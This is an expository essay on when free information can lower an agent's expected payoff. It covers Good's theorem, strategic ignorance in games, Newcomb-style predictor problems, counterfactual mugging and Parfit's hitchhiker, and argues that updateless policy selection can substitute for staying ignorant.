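# Updateless precommitment as a substitute for staying ignorant

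## Why free information should help, and when it can harm

An agent who expects some piece of knowledge to harm her can stay ignorant of it, or she can learn it after binding herself not to act on it. The story of Ulysses and the Sirens shows both methods. Ulysses has to sail past an island where the Sirens' song draws sailors onto the rocks. His crew stay ignorant of the song by stopping their ears with wax. Ulysses wants to hear it, so he orders them to tie him to the mast and to keep rowing however much he begs. He survives and learns what the Sirens sing. His method is *precommitment*, which means fixing a future action in advance so that he will take it even when he would then prefer another.

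The same methods are open to an agent whose danger comes from other people. A negotiator may do better by not knowing how far her client would go, because the other side would press her harder if she knew. *Strategic ignorance* means choosing not to learn something because of how others would respond to one's knowing it. Whoever stays ignorant loses every good use of the knowledge. Precommitment can avoid that loss if the agent can really bind herself and others can see that she has. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, is meant to achieve the same effect without an external constraint. An updateless agent learns the fact and then takes the action assigned to that fact by the plan that looked best before it learned anything. The question is how much reason such an agent would still have to stay ignorant. It arises only because knowledge can harm, which is surprising on the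 standard theory of rational choice.

### Good's theorem

In decision theory, an outcome's *utility* is a number that measures how much an agent wants it. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities she assigns before making an observation. The *conditional probability* of a state given an observation is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of the observation. An agent *conditionalizes* if she adopts this as her new probability for the state after making the observation. The *value of information* is the expected utility of deciding after an observation minus the expected utility of deciding without it.

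In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that this difference is never negative when the observation is free. Leonard Savage had proved a form of the result in 1954, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, as Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge*. The idea is that an informed agent can always make the choice it would have made without the information. In Savage's words, which Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, "the person is free to ignore the observation".

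Write K for the possible states of the world, A for the available actions, e for the possible results of the observation and U(A, K) for the utility of taking A in K. An agent who decides at once gets

max over A of Σ_K Pr(K) U(A, K).

Some result or other must occur, so the probabilities Pr(e | K) add up to one for each state, and the same quantity equals

max over A of Σ_e Σ_K Pr(K) Pr(e | K) U(A, K).

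An agent who waits for the result picks the best action for each e separately. Weighting each result by its probability, and using the fact that Pr(e) Pr(K | e) = Pr(K) Pr(e | K), she expects

Σ_e max over A of Σ_K Pr(K) Pr(e | K) U(A, K).

The two expressions differ only in whether the agent maximizes before or after summing over results. Choosing one action for all results never does better than choosing the best action for each, and it does worse whenever no single action is best for every result that might occur.

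A buyer considering a used car thinks it is good with probability 0.6. Buying it leaves her $1,000 better off if it is good and $1,200 worse off if it is bad, and we assume her utility equals money. Without more information, buying has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,200 = 120, so she buys. A mechanic then offers to inspect the car for free, and he is right 90 per cent of the time about both good and bad cars. He passes the car with probability 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. If he passes it, the probability that it is good rises to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93, and she buys it. If he fails it, the probability drops to about 0.14 and she walks away. Deciding after the inspection has an expected utility of 0.54 × 1,000 − 0.04 × 1,200 = 492, so the value of the information is 492 − 120 = 372. A mechanic who was right only 55 per cent of the time would neither help nor harm her, because she would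 buy the car even if he failed it.

Ramsey drew the point as a curve. For the car, the curve shows the expected utility of the best available action at each probability that the car is good. It is flat at zero until the probability reaches 6/11, where buying becomes worthwhile, and then it rises, so it only ever bends upwards. The inspection moves the buyer's probability from 0.6 to either 0.93 or 0.14, but the average stays at 0.6. On a curve that only bends upwards, the average height of two points is never below the curve's height at their average probability.

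### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the information is free, that the agent updates and chooses correctly, that the states don't depend on what she does, and that nobody else reacts to her knowing the information.

Information is free only if it has no fee and observing it leaves the states and the available actions unchanged. Skyrms illustrates a violation of the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but he uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry.

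The agent must also be certain that she will conditionalize and then take the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment reveals, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst action on offer. Ulysses is a case of this kind. He expects the song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, and he thinks now that they would be dangerous all the same. Put formally, his present probability of danger, conditional on his later probability being below 0.1, is still above 0.1. Someone who regards a coming change of belief as real learning has no such gap: conditional on her later probability being x, her present probability is x. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem asks nothing further of the learning process, so that it covers reflection and vague impressions as well as tidy experiments,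 though not Sirens. The crew's wax is therefore ignorance without being strategic ignorance, since the danger lies in what the song would do to their own judgement. (Doubts of a more ordinary sort about one's updating can also make it rational to refuse free and relevant information, as Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information*.)

The states must not depend on the act. The car example meets this condition, since buying the car makes it neither good nor bad. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list this kind of dependence as a separate source of failure. They add some technical conditions on the agent's probabilities. One of these, that the probabilities be precise, matters even for an agent on her own. Wheeler says that he would pay up to 10 euros for a ticket worth 100 if Germany wins the next World Cup, and might refuse to sell such a ticket for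 less than 90. Prices so far apart don't determine a single probability, and he argues that free information can have negative value for people in this condition even when no other player is involved.

The last assumption is easy to overlook because Good's agent faces only nature, and the weather does not change when somebody reads the forecast. But people can change their behavior in response to what someone else knows. Wheeler's first example is George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used car market. The dealer knows which of his cars are bad. His customers know that he knows, so they fear paying a good car's price for a bad one and may refuse to buy. Dealers have got around this by offering warranties, which tell customers what the dealer knows. In principle, trade would also recover if the dealer became as ignorant as his customers.

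### A game in which knowing the state is a loss

Wheeler uses a small game from the economist Martin Osborne to isolate the effect. Player 1 chooses T or B and Player 2 chooses L, M or R, each without seeing the other's choice. The world is in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. Each cell of the table lists Player 1's payoff, then Player 2's. Osborne allows Player 2's payoffs in the top row to vary within limits, and the table uses one allowed set of values.

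| | State 1: L | State 1: M | State 1: R | State 2: L | State 2: M | State 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If neither player knows the state, L is best for Player 2 whatever Player 1 does. Against B, L gives her 2, while M and R each give her 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.5. Against T, L gives her 0.2, while M and R each average 0.15. Player 1 can work this out, so he plays B, his best reply to L, and each player gets 2.

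Now suppose Player 2 learns the state and Player 1 knows that she has. Her best column is R in state 1 and M in state 2, again whatever Player 1 does, so she never plays L. Player 1 would get nothing from B, so he switches to T. He gets 1 and she gets 0.3. The value of the information to her is 0.3 − 2 = −1.7, even though it was free and she made no mistake in using it.

If Player 1 had learned the state in secret, she would still have expected L, played B, and collected 3. So knowing the state is worth +1 to her if he doesn't know she has learned it, and −1.7 if he does.

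Savage's remark about ignoring the observation still holds for Player 2, but it no longer helps her, because Player 1 has no reason to believe that she will ignore what she knows. If he could see her precommit to L, he would play B, and she would get 2 again while knowing the state. Player 1 prefers B as long as he expects L with a probability above one half, so she could do better by committing to play L in state 1 and, in state 2, to play M nearly always and L just often enough to keep him at B. That would give her slightly under 2.5, compared with 2 for ignorance. With a well-chosen commitment, she gives up only as much use of her knowledge as Player 1's cooperation requires, instead of all of it.

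### What game theorists identify as the cause

In *The Positive Value of Information*, Neyman (1991) objects to concluding from such cases that information hurt Player 2, because that means comparing the equilibria of two different games. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone.) The games differ both in what Player 2 knows about the state and in what Player 1 knows about Player 2. Neyman instead compares the two situations within one larger game that contains both, and proves that a player cannot be worse off at equilibrium when her information becomes finer and nobody else's does.

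Osborne's table extends easily to a larger game of this kind. Suppose chance informs Player 2 of the state with probability r, and Player 1 knows r but not whether she was informed. An uninformed Player 2 plays L and an informed one does not, so B is worth 2(1 − r) to Player 1 while T is worth 1. When r is below one half he plays B, and she gets 3 if informed and 2 if not. When r is above one half he plays T, and she gets 0.3 if informed and 0.2 if not. At any fixed r she is better off informed. She is harmed when r rises past one half, because Player 1 then thinks she is probably informed and switches to T. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, interpret Neyman's result the same way, saying that a player may prefer not to receive information because the others would know that she was receiving it.

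This identifies exactly where the harm comes from, but it does not remove the harm for someone who cannot learn in private. If Player 1 watches Player 2 open the envelope, he will know that she has the information, so she is right to leave it shut. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* connects this point with Good's assumptions. A player's environment includes her competitors, and her experiments on another part of it may change what they do, so the states of the world may no longer be independent of her actions. For Player 2, Player 1's choice between T and B is an unknown fact about the world, and its probability depends on whether she looks.

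In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) studied the problem from the information provider's side. Their "maven" knows something that matters to the players of a game he takes no part in, and they analyse which outcomes he can make the game's only equilibrium by passing information on. In Osborne's game, a maven could cut Player 2's payoff from 2 to 0.3 by telling her the state in Player 1's presence, so she would pay him up to 1.7 to keep quiet.

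An informed player's move can also reveal what he knows. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) retells a card game from *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003). One player guesses aloud whether a card is red or black, and then the other guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player contradicts the first and each gets $3 on average. When both know it, both name it and get $2 each. The first player also gets only $2 if he alone knows the colour and the second player knows that he does, because she copies his guess. If he had learned the colour secretly, she would have contradicted him and he would have won $6.

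Both of these games mix conflict with common interest, and the harm seems to require that mixture. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, more information never lowers a player's equilibrium payoff, as Lehrer and Rosenberg note. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend the result to a broad class of games with infinitely many possible actions and observations. A zero-sum player's equilibrium payoff is exactly what she could guarantee herself against any opponent, and more information can't lower that guarantee because she is free to ignore it. Learning the state likewise raises Player 2's guarantee from 0.2 to 0.3, but she had been getting 2, and the rest of that depended on Player 1's willingness to play B. At the opposite extreme, Bassan and colleagues describe games in which every player benefits from more information. Once the players in these games have the information,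 only one combination of payoffs is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain on it without somebody else losing, so the players have no conflict over which efficient outcome to reach.

### Predictors, and two theories of choice

Player 1 switches to T because he forecasts what an informed Player 2 would do. This makes him a *predictor*, an agent that forecasts what another agent would do and acts on the forecast. Two theories of rational choice differ mainly on how an agent should choose when a predictor has already acted.

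*Causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. When a CDT agent compares actions, she keeps the same probabilities for anything they cannot influence, such as a forecast already made. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) recommends the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. An EDT agent therefore also values an action as evidence of good things it does not cause.

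Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. An experimenter has already predicted her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if he predicted that she would take that box alone. Suppose his prediction is right 70 per cent of the time whichever choice she makes. Under EDT, she takes only the opaque box, because her expected payoff is $700,000 given that she takes it alone and $301,000 given that she takes both. Under CDT, she takes both, because the million is either already in the opaque box or not, and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

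Skyrms then adds an offer of free information. The agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the experimenter's forecasts are just as accurate for people who look. Once an EDT agent has seen the contents, her choice is no longer evidence of anything she cares about, so she too takes both boxes. She therefore expects $301,000 if she looks and $700,000 if she does not, and she turns the offer down. Good's theorem thus fails for EDT, though Skyrms proves that it holds for CDT. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she looks, so looking is worth nothing to her.

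CDT agents can still have reason to choose ignorance strategically. When Player 1 observes whether Player 2 learns the state, her learning it causes him to switch, so a CDT agent takes that effect into account and stays ignorant. Unless something binds her, she cannot learn the state and keep her payoff of 2. Once she knows the state, R or M gives her a higher payoff than L whatever Player 1 has chosen, so she plays that action instead, as Player 1 correctly expects.

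An EDT agent in the same position might play L without precommitting, if Player 1 could predict her in particular rather than informed players in general. Suppose he predicts her choice correctly with probability q, whichever column she chooses, and plays B when he expects L and T otherwise. Her expected payoff is then 0.2 + 1.8q if she plays L and 3 − 2.7q if she plays the column that fits the state. L is better once q exceeds about 0.62, so she plays it even though she knows the state. This works only if she cannot see Player 1's move before choosing. If she saw that he had already played B, her choice would give her no further evidence about his move, so she would take the 3, and a Player 1 who predicted this would play T.

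## Choosing a policy before learning the facts

An EDT agent in Player 2's position can play L while knowing the state, but only if she cannot see Player 1's move. In Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, from 2006, the agent can see the predictor's move. Box A holds $1,000 and box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and she can look into both before taking either B alone or both boxes. The predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, has put the million in B only if he expected her to take B alone on seeing both boxes full.

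Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare how agents with different decision theories fare in this problem. Their calculations treat money as utility and assume that the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing full boxes, so her response to an empty box does not affect what he puts in it. We also assume that if she wears a blindfold, and so has a single choice to make, he forecasts that choice with the same accuracy.

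An agent is *updateful* if she evaluates each action by probabilities revised on everything she has observed. CDT and EDT agents, as philosophers usually describe them, are updateful. If such an agent sees a million dollars in B, she takes both boxes, because that gets her $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. She also takes both if she sees that B is empty, because that gets her $1,000 rather than nothing. The predictor nearly always foresees this and leaves B empty, so her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

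A blindfold would make an EDT agent much richer. If she cannot see into the boxes, taking B alone is strong evidence that it contains the million. She expects 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 from B alone and $11,000 from both, so she takes B alone. The value of information to her is 11,000 − 990,000 = −$979,000, so she would pay anything less than $979,000 for the blindfold. Skyrms's EDT agent refused a free look into the opaque box for the same reason.

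A CDT agent takes both boxes with or without the blindfold, as she does in the original problem, and expects $11,000 either way, so the value of information to her is zero. She would gain from a binding commitment made before the predictor's forecast, because it would cause him to fill B. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both CDT and EDT agents would accept such a commitment if they knew about the problem in advance.

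The fourth agent looks into the boxes, and nothing binds her. She selects a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make, and then takes the action it assigns to what she sees. With two possible observations and two actions, there are four policies.

| If B is full, take | If B is empty, take | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | both | $990,010 |
| B alone | B alone | $990,000 |
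| both | both | $11,000 |
| both | B alone | $10,010 |

She chooses the policy in the top row. With probability 0.99 the predictor is right, B is full, and she gets the million. With probability 0.01 he is wrong and B is empty, so she takes the $1,000 from A.

She does better than the blindfolded EDT agent because a blindfold forces its wearer to do the same thing in both cases, which leaves only the two middle rows. The agent who looks gives up using what she sees only in the case where the predictor would have penalized her for using it. When the predictor has made a mistake, she sees that the million is missing and takes the thousand. That is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = $10 in expectation, and would be worth $100 if the predictor were right only 90 per cent of the time.

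The $10 depends on the assumption about the predictor. Suppose instead that he fills B only if he expects the agent to take B alone *whatever she sees*. The policy in the top row then yields 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990, because he usually foresees that she would take both boxes on finding B empty. The best policy is now to take B alone in both cases, which yields $990,000. This is the same as with the blindfold, so looking now neither helps nor hurts.

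### Where Good's proof breaks

Good's theorem that free information never has negative value rests on a step that fails here. Write π for a policy and π(e) for the action it assigns to the observation e. Under Good's assumptions, the expected utility of a policy by the agent's prior is

V(π) = Σ_e Σ_K Pr(K) Pr(e | K) U(π(e), K).

The probabilities in this sum are the same for every policy, so changing the action assigned to one observation changes only that observation's term. The agent can therefore find the best policy by finding the best action for each observation separately. An updateful agent waits for the observation and then picks the best action, so under Good's assumptions she acts as the best policy prescribes.

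A predictor who responds to the agent's policy makes the probability of each observation depend on what she would do after making it. Write Pr(e; π) for the probability that an agent with policy π observes e, and u(a, e) for the expected utility of action a once she has observed e. In the transparent Newcomb problem,

V(π) = Σ_e Pr(e; π) u(π(e), e).

An updateful agent maximizes u at every observation. But because she is predictable, her way of choosing also changes the weights, and can shift them towards observations where even the best action is worth little.

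An agent who always takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 when B is full and $1,000 when it is empty. An agent who always takes only B gets $1,000,000 when it is full and nothing when it is empty. Taking both is therefore $1,000 better whether the agent sees that B is full or empty. It would also be $1,000 better on average if both agents had the same chance of finding B full. But the agent who takes both finds B full 1 per cent of the time, while the agent who takes only B finds it full 99 per cent of the time, so the agent who takes both is $979,000 worse off on average.

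Learning a fact can harm an EDT agent only if the observation itself depends on her later choice. It is not enough for some other part of the world to depend on it. In the original Newcomb problem, where box B is opaque, she can safely accept tomorrow's weather forecast. Her choice is evidence about whether the box contains the million, but not about which forecast she will read, so she takes only box B whatever the forecast.

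### Choosing after learning, and choosing how to respond

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow separate two activities that Good's theorem does not distinguish: learning the answer to a question before acting, and making one's action *depend* on the answer, which may require no learning. Someone who bets on a coin through a computer could program it to bet on heads if the coin is made of one metal and on tails if it is made of another, without ever learning which metal it is.

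Their principle of *Conditionality* holds that a rational agent will make her action depend on the answer to any question whenever she can do so for free. Suppose an agent can bet on heads or on tails. If she can also make the bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow, she has four options, including betting on heads whatever the weather and betting on tails whatever the weather. She still has both original options, so the best of the four is at least as good as the best of the two. The argument assumes only that she can rank her options consistently, not that she maximizes expected utility.

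Good's theorem follows from Conditionality only if choosing after learning the answer leads to the same result as choosing from the menu of conditional acts. Ahmed and Salow call this assumption *Equivalence* and use the Allais paradox to show that it can fail even without a predictor. A fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. The first choice is between $5 million if the number is from 2 to 11 and $1 million if it is from 1 to 11. The second choice adds $1 million to each prospect if the number is 12 or higher, which makes the $1 million prize certain. Most people choose the $5 million prospect in the first choice and the certain $1 million in the second.

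Suppose that someone with these preferences can find out for free, before choosing, whether the number is 12 or higher. If it is, the two options within each choice pay the same. If it is not, both choices offer the same options, so she will rank them the same way in each. Looking will therefore make her willing, in one of the two choices, to take the option she now rejects. By her present preferences, she should not look before making that choice. But she could look safely if she could first commit to a plan, because one available plan is to take the certain million whatever she learns. These preferences are irrational under standard expected utility theory. Ahmed and Salow leave open whether they really are irrational and claim only that the answer is not obvious.

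The equivalence also fails for an EDT agent in front of the transparent boxes. If she could program her hand before looking, she would choose the policy in the top row of the table. If she looks first and then decides, she takes both boxes. The blindfold and the program both protect her from that later choice, but the program earns her $10 more.

Another of their cases shows a limit on what policies can do. A clock has one hand and 60 unmarked positions, and a glance tells the agent where the hand is only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she thinks the position is probably even, although it is odd. Looking supports the wrong answer in the same way at every position. A bet on "odd" or on "even" costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. She would decline both bets before looking, but after looking she buys the one that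 loses.

She cannot profit from a policy of betting against whatever her evidence supports. According to Ahmed and Salow, this is because she cannot tell exactly what her evidence is. If she could tell that it was "52, 53 or 54", she could work out that the hand was at 53. A policy can assign different actions only to observations that the agent can tell apart. She can still protect herself with a policy of refusing every bet, because this does not require her to tell any observations apart.

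### Policy selection, UDT and FDT

*Policy selection* means choosing the best whole policy first and then taking the action it assigns to what one has observed. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call decision theories that work this way *updateless*, because the agent picks a policy before she updates on her observations. An updateless agent evaluates policies by her prior, even after making observations.

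An updateless agent still takes in the facts, though the name can suggest otherwise. If she sees a million in box B, she knows it is there, and her policy can use that fact in any way. But when she calculates which policy is best, she still counts the cases in which she would have seen something else. She can do this calculation after looking into the boxes, using the probabilities she held beforehand, and then act on the result. Ulysses, by contrast, had to know in advance that the Sirens were coming and find some rope. Yudkowsky and Soares cite as an advantage of their own theory that agents don't need the foresight or expense of such preparations.

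Soares and Fallenstein argue that, judged by the prior, selecting a policy in advance is never worse than choosing an action after updating. A policy selector can always select the policy that an updateful agent would follow. The reverse is not always possible, because an updateful agent abandons any policy whose assigned action looks worse than another once she has made the observation.

Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT), proposed in 2009, combines policy selection with the idea that an agent's choice determines what every copy of its algorithm does. The second idea matters when two identical deterministic agents, in separate rooms, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent assigns some fixed probability p to the other's cooperating, so she expects 2p if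 she cooperates and 2p + 1 if she defects. She defects, and so does her copy. Selecting a policy in advance would not change this, since neither agent observes anything before choosing. A UDT agent reasons that the same algorithm determines both choices, so both get 2 if it outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect". She therefore cooperates.

The second idea also matters in the transparent-box problem. An agent who chooses among whole policies but counts only their causal effects will take both boxes in every case if she first hears of the problem after the predictor has filled them, because none of her policies can then affect what is in B. To get the million by causal reasoning alone, she would have to evaluate her policies from a time before the prediction. A UDT agent doesn't need that earlier starting point, because she treats the prediction as varying with the output of her algorithm.

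*Functional decision theory* (FDT) develops this second idea. An FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both compute 6288 + 1048, they display the same number, although neither causes the other to do so. An agent and a good predictor's mental model of her are related in the same way. Both calculators may also happen to be pink, but if one had been another color, the other would still have been pink. An FDT agent ignores correlations of this kind, while an EDT agent may be influenced by them.

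Yudkowsky and Soares work out how an FDT agent chooses when she has already seen the million. She compares what would happen if her decision procedure output "B alone" on seeing both boxes full with what would happen if it output "both". Let q be the probability she assigns to taking both boxes if she finds B empty. She expects 990,000 + 10q if the output is "B alone" and 10,010 + 990q if it is "both". The first figure is larger for every q between 0 and 1, so she leaves the thousand behind.

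A natural objection is that she can see that B is full, so she can take the extra thousand as well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines her decision procedure having a different output, and the predictor would probably have foreseen that output and left B empty. On their account, she still believes what she sees and does not think that her choice sends a signal into the past.

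The two theories overlap heavily. UDT uses the prior to choose a whole policy, while FDT is more explicit about which parts of the world vary with the choice. In Yudkowsky and Soares's equations, an FDT agent chooses an output for one observation at a time. They prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, but they say the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. Neither theory has a general method for working out what would be different if an algorithm had a different output from its actual one. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already knows these dependencies, and they describe finding them as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the dependencies are given in the description of the predictor.

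### A policy that costs money in the world where it applies

The agent who leaves $1,000 in box A still goes home with a million, but in *counterfactual mugging* the agent is asked to give up money after she has lost any chance of a reward. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100 and gives her nothing in return. If it lands tails, he works out whether she would have paid on heads, and if so he gives her $1,000. The agent knows all this when the coin lands heads and he asks her for the $100.

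An updateful agent refuses because the coin landed heads, and paying would only lose her $100. An updateless agent compares the two policies using the probabilities she had before the toss. Paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1,000 = $450 and refusing is worth $0, so she pays. Her payment is like an insurance premium that comes due only after the homeowner learns there was no fire.

A CDT or EDT agent who had to decide before seeing the coin would also authorize the payment, and would expect $450. If she sees the coin first, she refuses and expects nothing. The value of information to her is therefore −$450, and she would pay up to $450 to decide without looking. An updateless agent expects $450 whether or not she sees the coin first, so the value of information to her is zero.

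Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If he is right with probability p whichever policy she has, a payer expects 500p − 50 and a refuser expects 500(1 − p), so paying is better once p exceeds 0.55. The value of paying also depends on the prior probability of tails. With a perfect predictor and a biased coin, it is positive only if that probability is above 1/11.

Good's proof fails in a slightly different way here. The agent sees heads half the time whatever her policy is, so the weights on the observations stay fixed. But her payoff on tails depends on the action her policy assigns to heads. She can no longer improve her policy one observation at a time, because a change that earns her $100 on heads costs her $1,000 on tails.

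This example shows most clearly what an updateless agent gives up. If the coin lands heads, she loses $100 and never receives anything that makes up for it. She accepts the loss because, by her prior, the gain on tails outweighs it. People disagree about whether someone who already knows the coin landed heads should still care about that gain.

### The argument against staying ignorant

These cases suggest a general argument. Among the policies open to an informed agent are the constant ones, which assign the same action to every observation and so ignore the information. Write V₀(a) for the expected utility of taking action a in ignorance, and V₁(π) for the expected utility of learning the fact and following policy π. Write ā for the constant policy of taking a whatever one observes. If ignoring the information is as good as not having it, so that V₁(ā) = V₀(a) for every action a, then

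max over π of V₁(π) ≥ max over a of V₁(ā) = max over a of V₀(a).

The left-hand side is what the best informed policy is worth, and the right-hand side is what ignorance is worth. An agent who can have the former has no reason to prefer the latter. This is Savage's remark that one is free to ignore an observation, but now the agent has to be free to ignore it *as a matter of policy*, and others have to treat her accordingly. The argument needs four premises:

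1. The agent will follow the policy she selects.
2. Other agents respond to her policy and not to her knowledge as such.
3. She can select the policy without first using the information.
4. Her prior covers the possibilities that matter.

The predictor forecasts what the agent will do, whatever she intends. An EDT agent who resolves to leave the $1,000 behind, but reconsiders when she sees the million, can expect $11,000 like any other updateful agent. Ulysses used a rope to hold himself to his policy, but an updateless agent is supposed to follow hers because it is the standard by which she chooses, so she still wants to follow it when she sees the full boxes. Some philosophers deny that it is rational to choose this way.

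**How others respond.** The condition that V₁(ā) = V₀(a) can easily fail. In Osborne's game, a visible commitment let Player 2 learn the state and still get 2, or even nearly 2.5. A policy that Player 1 can recognize would do the same, raising the value of information to her from −1.7 to almost +0.5. But if Player 1 can see only that she has opened the envelope, and plays T against anyone who has, then L gives her 0.2 and the best she can do is 0.3. Her policy doesn't influence him because he cannot see it. A policy can remove only the harms that come from what others expect the agent to do with her knowledge.

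Someone who learns that the coin landed heads, and only then asks which policy has the best prospects from here on, will select the policy of refusing. To benefit from policy selection, she must keep using a probability of one half for heads. She cannot instead learn everything and then decide, case by case, which facts to act on, because that decision would itself depend on the facts. Remembering the old probability and calculating with it is easy with a coin, but much harder when the agent acquires the dangerous information through the same reasoning she needs to select a policy.

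The inequality compares expected utilities calculated from the agent's prior, so if the prior is bad, the policy it favors can do poorly. Suppose an agent facing the transparent boxes is certain that the predictor cares only about her response to full boxes. She chooses the policy in the top row of the table to gain the extra $10. If the predictor is in fact stricter and fills B only for people who would take B alone whatever they saw, she can expect $10,990, while a blindfolded EDT agent still expects $990,000. If she had given the stricter predictor a probability of more than about one in 98,000, she would have chosen to always take B alone, and looking would have cost her nothing. An agent who has never thought of such a predictor cannot allow for one.

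The inequality also holds when the agent has no single precise prior. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) considers a decision-maker whose evidence supports a set of probability distributions and who ranks policies by their worst expected payoff over that set. Iskandar proves that, under this rule, free information never has negative value if policies that ignore the signal are available. Each such policy has the same worst expected payoff as taking the corresponding action in ignorance, so the best available policy is at least as good as staying ignorant.

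Information can be harmful when the model excludes policies that ignore the signal. In Iskandar's example, a signal and a hidden state each take the value 0 or 1. Betting pays 1 if they match and −1 if they don't, and staying out pays 0. The set contains two basic distributions. The signal and state always match under one and never match under the other, and both signals are equally likely under each. An agent who ignores the signal can stay out and guarantee herself 0. If she has to bet on one signal and stay out on the other, she expects ½ under one distribution and −½ under the other. Her guaranteed value therefore falls from 0 to −½, so the value of the free signal is −½.

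Iskandar does not claim this as a new general theorem about when information harms. The model also assumes much of what is in dispute, namely that the agent ranks whole policies before the signal arrives and then carries out the one she chose, and that no predictor reacts to her. The result therefore need not conflict with Wheeler's claim that free information can harm people with imprecise probabilities. Someone who ranks her actions again after the signal may no longer want to take the action that ignoring it would require. Iskandar's theorem supports the comparison of menus at the center of the argument, for agents with less definite beliefs than Good assumed, but it cannot show whether real agents satisfy the first three premises.

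Yudkowsky and Soares instead use the value of information as a reason to accept FDT. They start from the common view that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off, since she can ignore any information she expects to mislead her. They therefore find it alarming that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem. They say FDT agents never expect to lose by learning something, because they already act as they would have precommitted to act.

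This is an incomplete case for FDT over its rivals, because a CDT agent would not pay for the blindfold either. She gets $11,000 with or without it. The FDT agent's advantage is that she gets $990,010. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less accept this when they write that the argument from utility gives the value-of-information argument its "teeth". They add that they would plausibly endorse blinding oneself if it really were important for getting more utility in some situation.

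An FDT agent can still do better by staying ignorant when other people respond to what she chooses to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their general claims for FDT to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves. Opening an envelope is behavior, so a problem can be fair even if other people respond to it. If Player 1 plays T against anyone who has opened the envelope, an FDT agent in Player 2's position would expect 0.3 from opening it and 2 from leaving it shut, so under FDT she should leave it shut.

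## Keeping promises and refusing blackmail with full knowledge

People often claim that ignorance helps with promises and threats. A person may be easier to trust if she cannot tell when breaking her promise would benefit her, and nobody gains by threatening someone who will never hear the threat. A fully informed agent can get both benefits by following the right policy, provided that other people can predict what she will do.

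### A ride out of the desert

In a problem that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city, but only if she promises to pay $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. Nothing can force her to pay once she is safe, but the driver can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares count being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000.

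Once a CDT agent reaches the city, she sees nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent doesn't pay either, because she is already safe and learning that she was $1,000 poorer would only be bad news. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly say that she will pay. If they say it anyway, the driver catches the lie 99 times in 100 and leaves, so each agent's expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent who would pay can truthfully say so. With probability 0.99 the driver believes her and she pays $1,000, and with probability 0.01 the driver takes her for a liar and leaves her to die, so her expected loss is $990 + $10,000 = $10,990.

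This is the transparent Newcomb problem in another setting. Arriving in the city corresponds to seeing the million in box B, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the thousand in box A. Adding $1,001,000 to both results gives the same figures as before, $990,010 and $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but still take both boxes. One explanation they suggest is that the desert story has moral overtones, since a passenger who doesn't pay betrays someone who saved her life. If they are right, the common feeling that one should pay is only weak evidence for policy selection, because ordinary gratitude would produce the same feeling.

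Because the agent's life is worth a thousand times the fare, paying is the better policy even if the driver is only slightly better than chance at detecting lies. The driver needs to be right more than about 50.03 per cent of the time.

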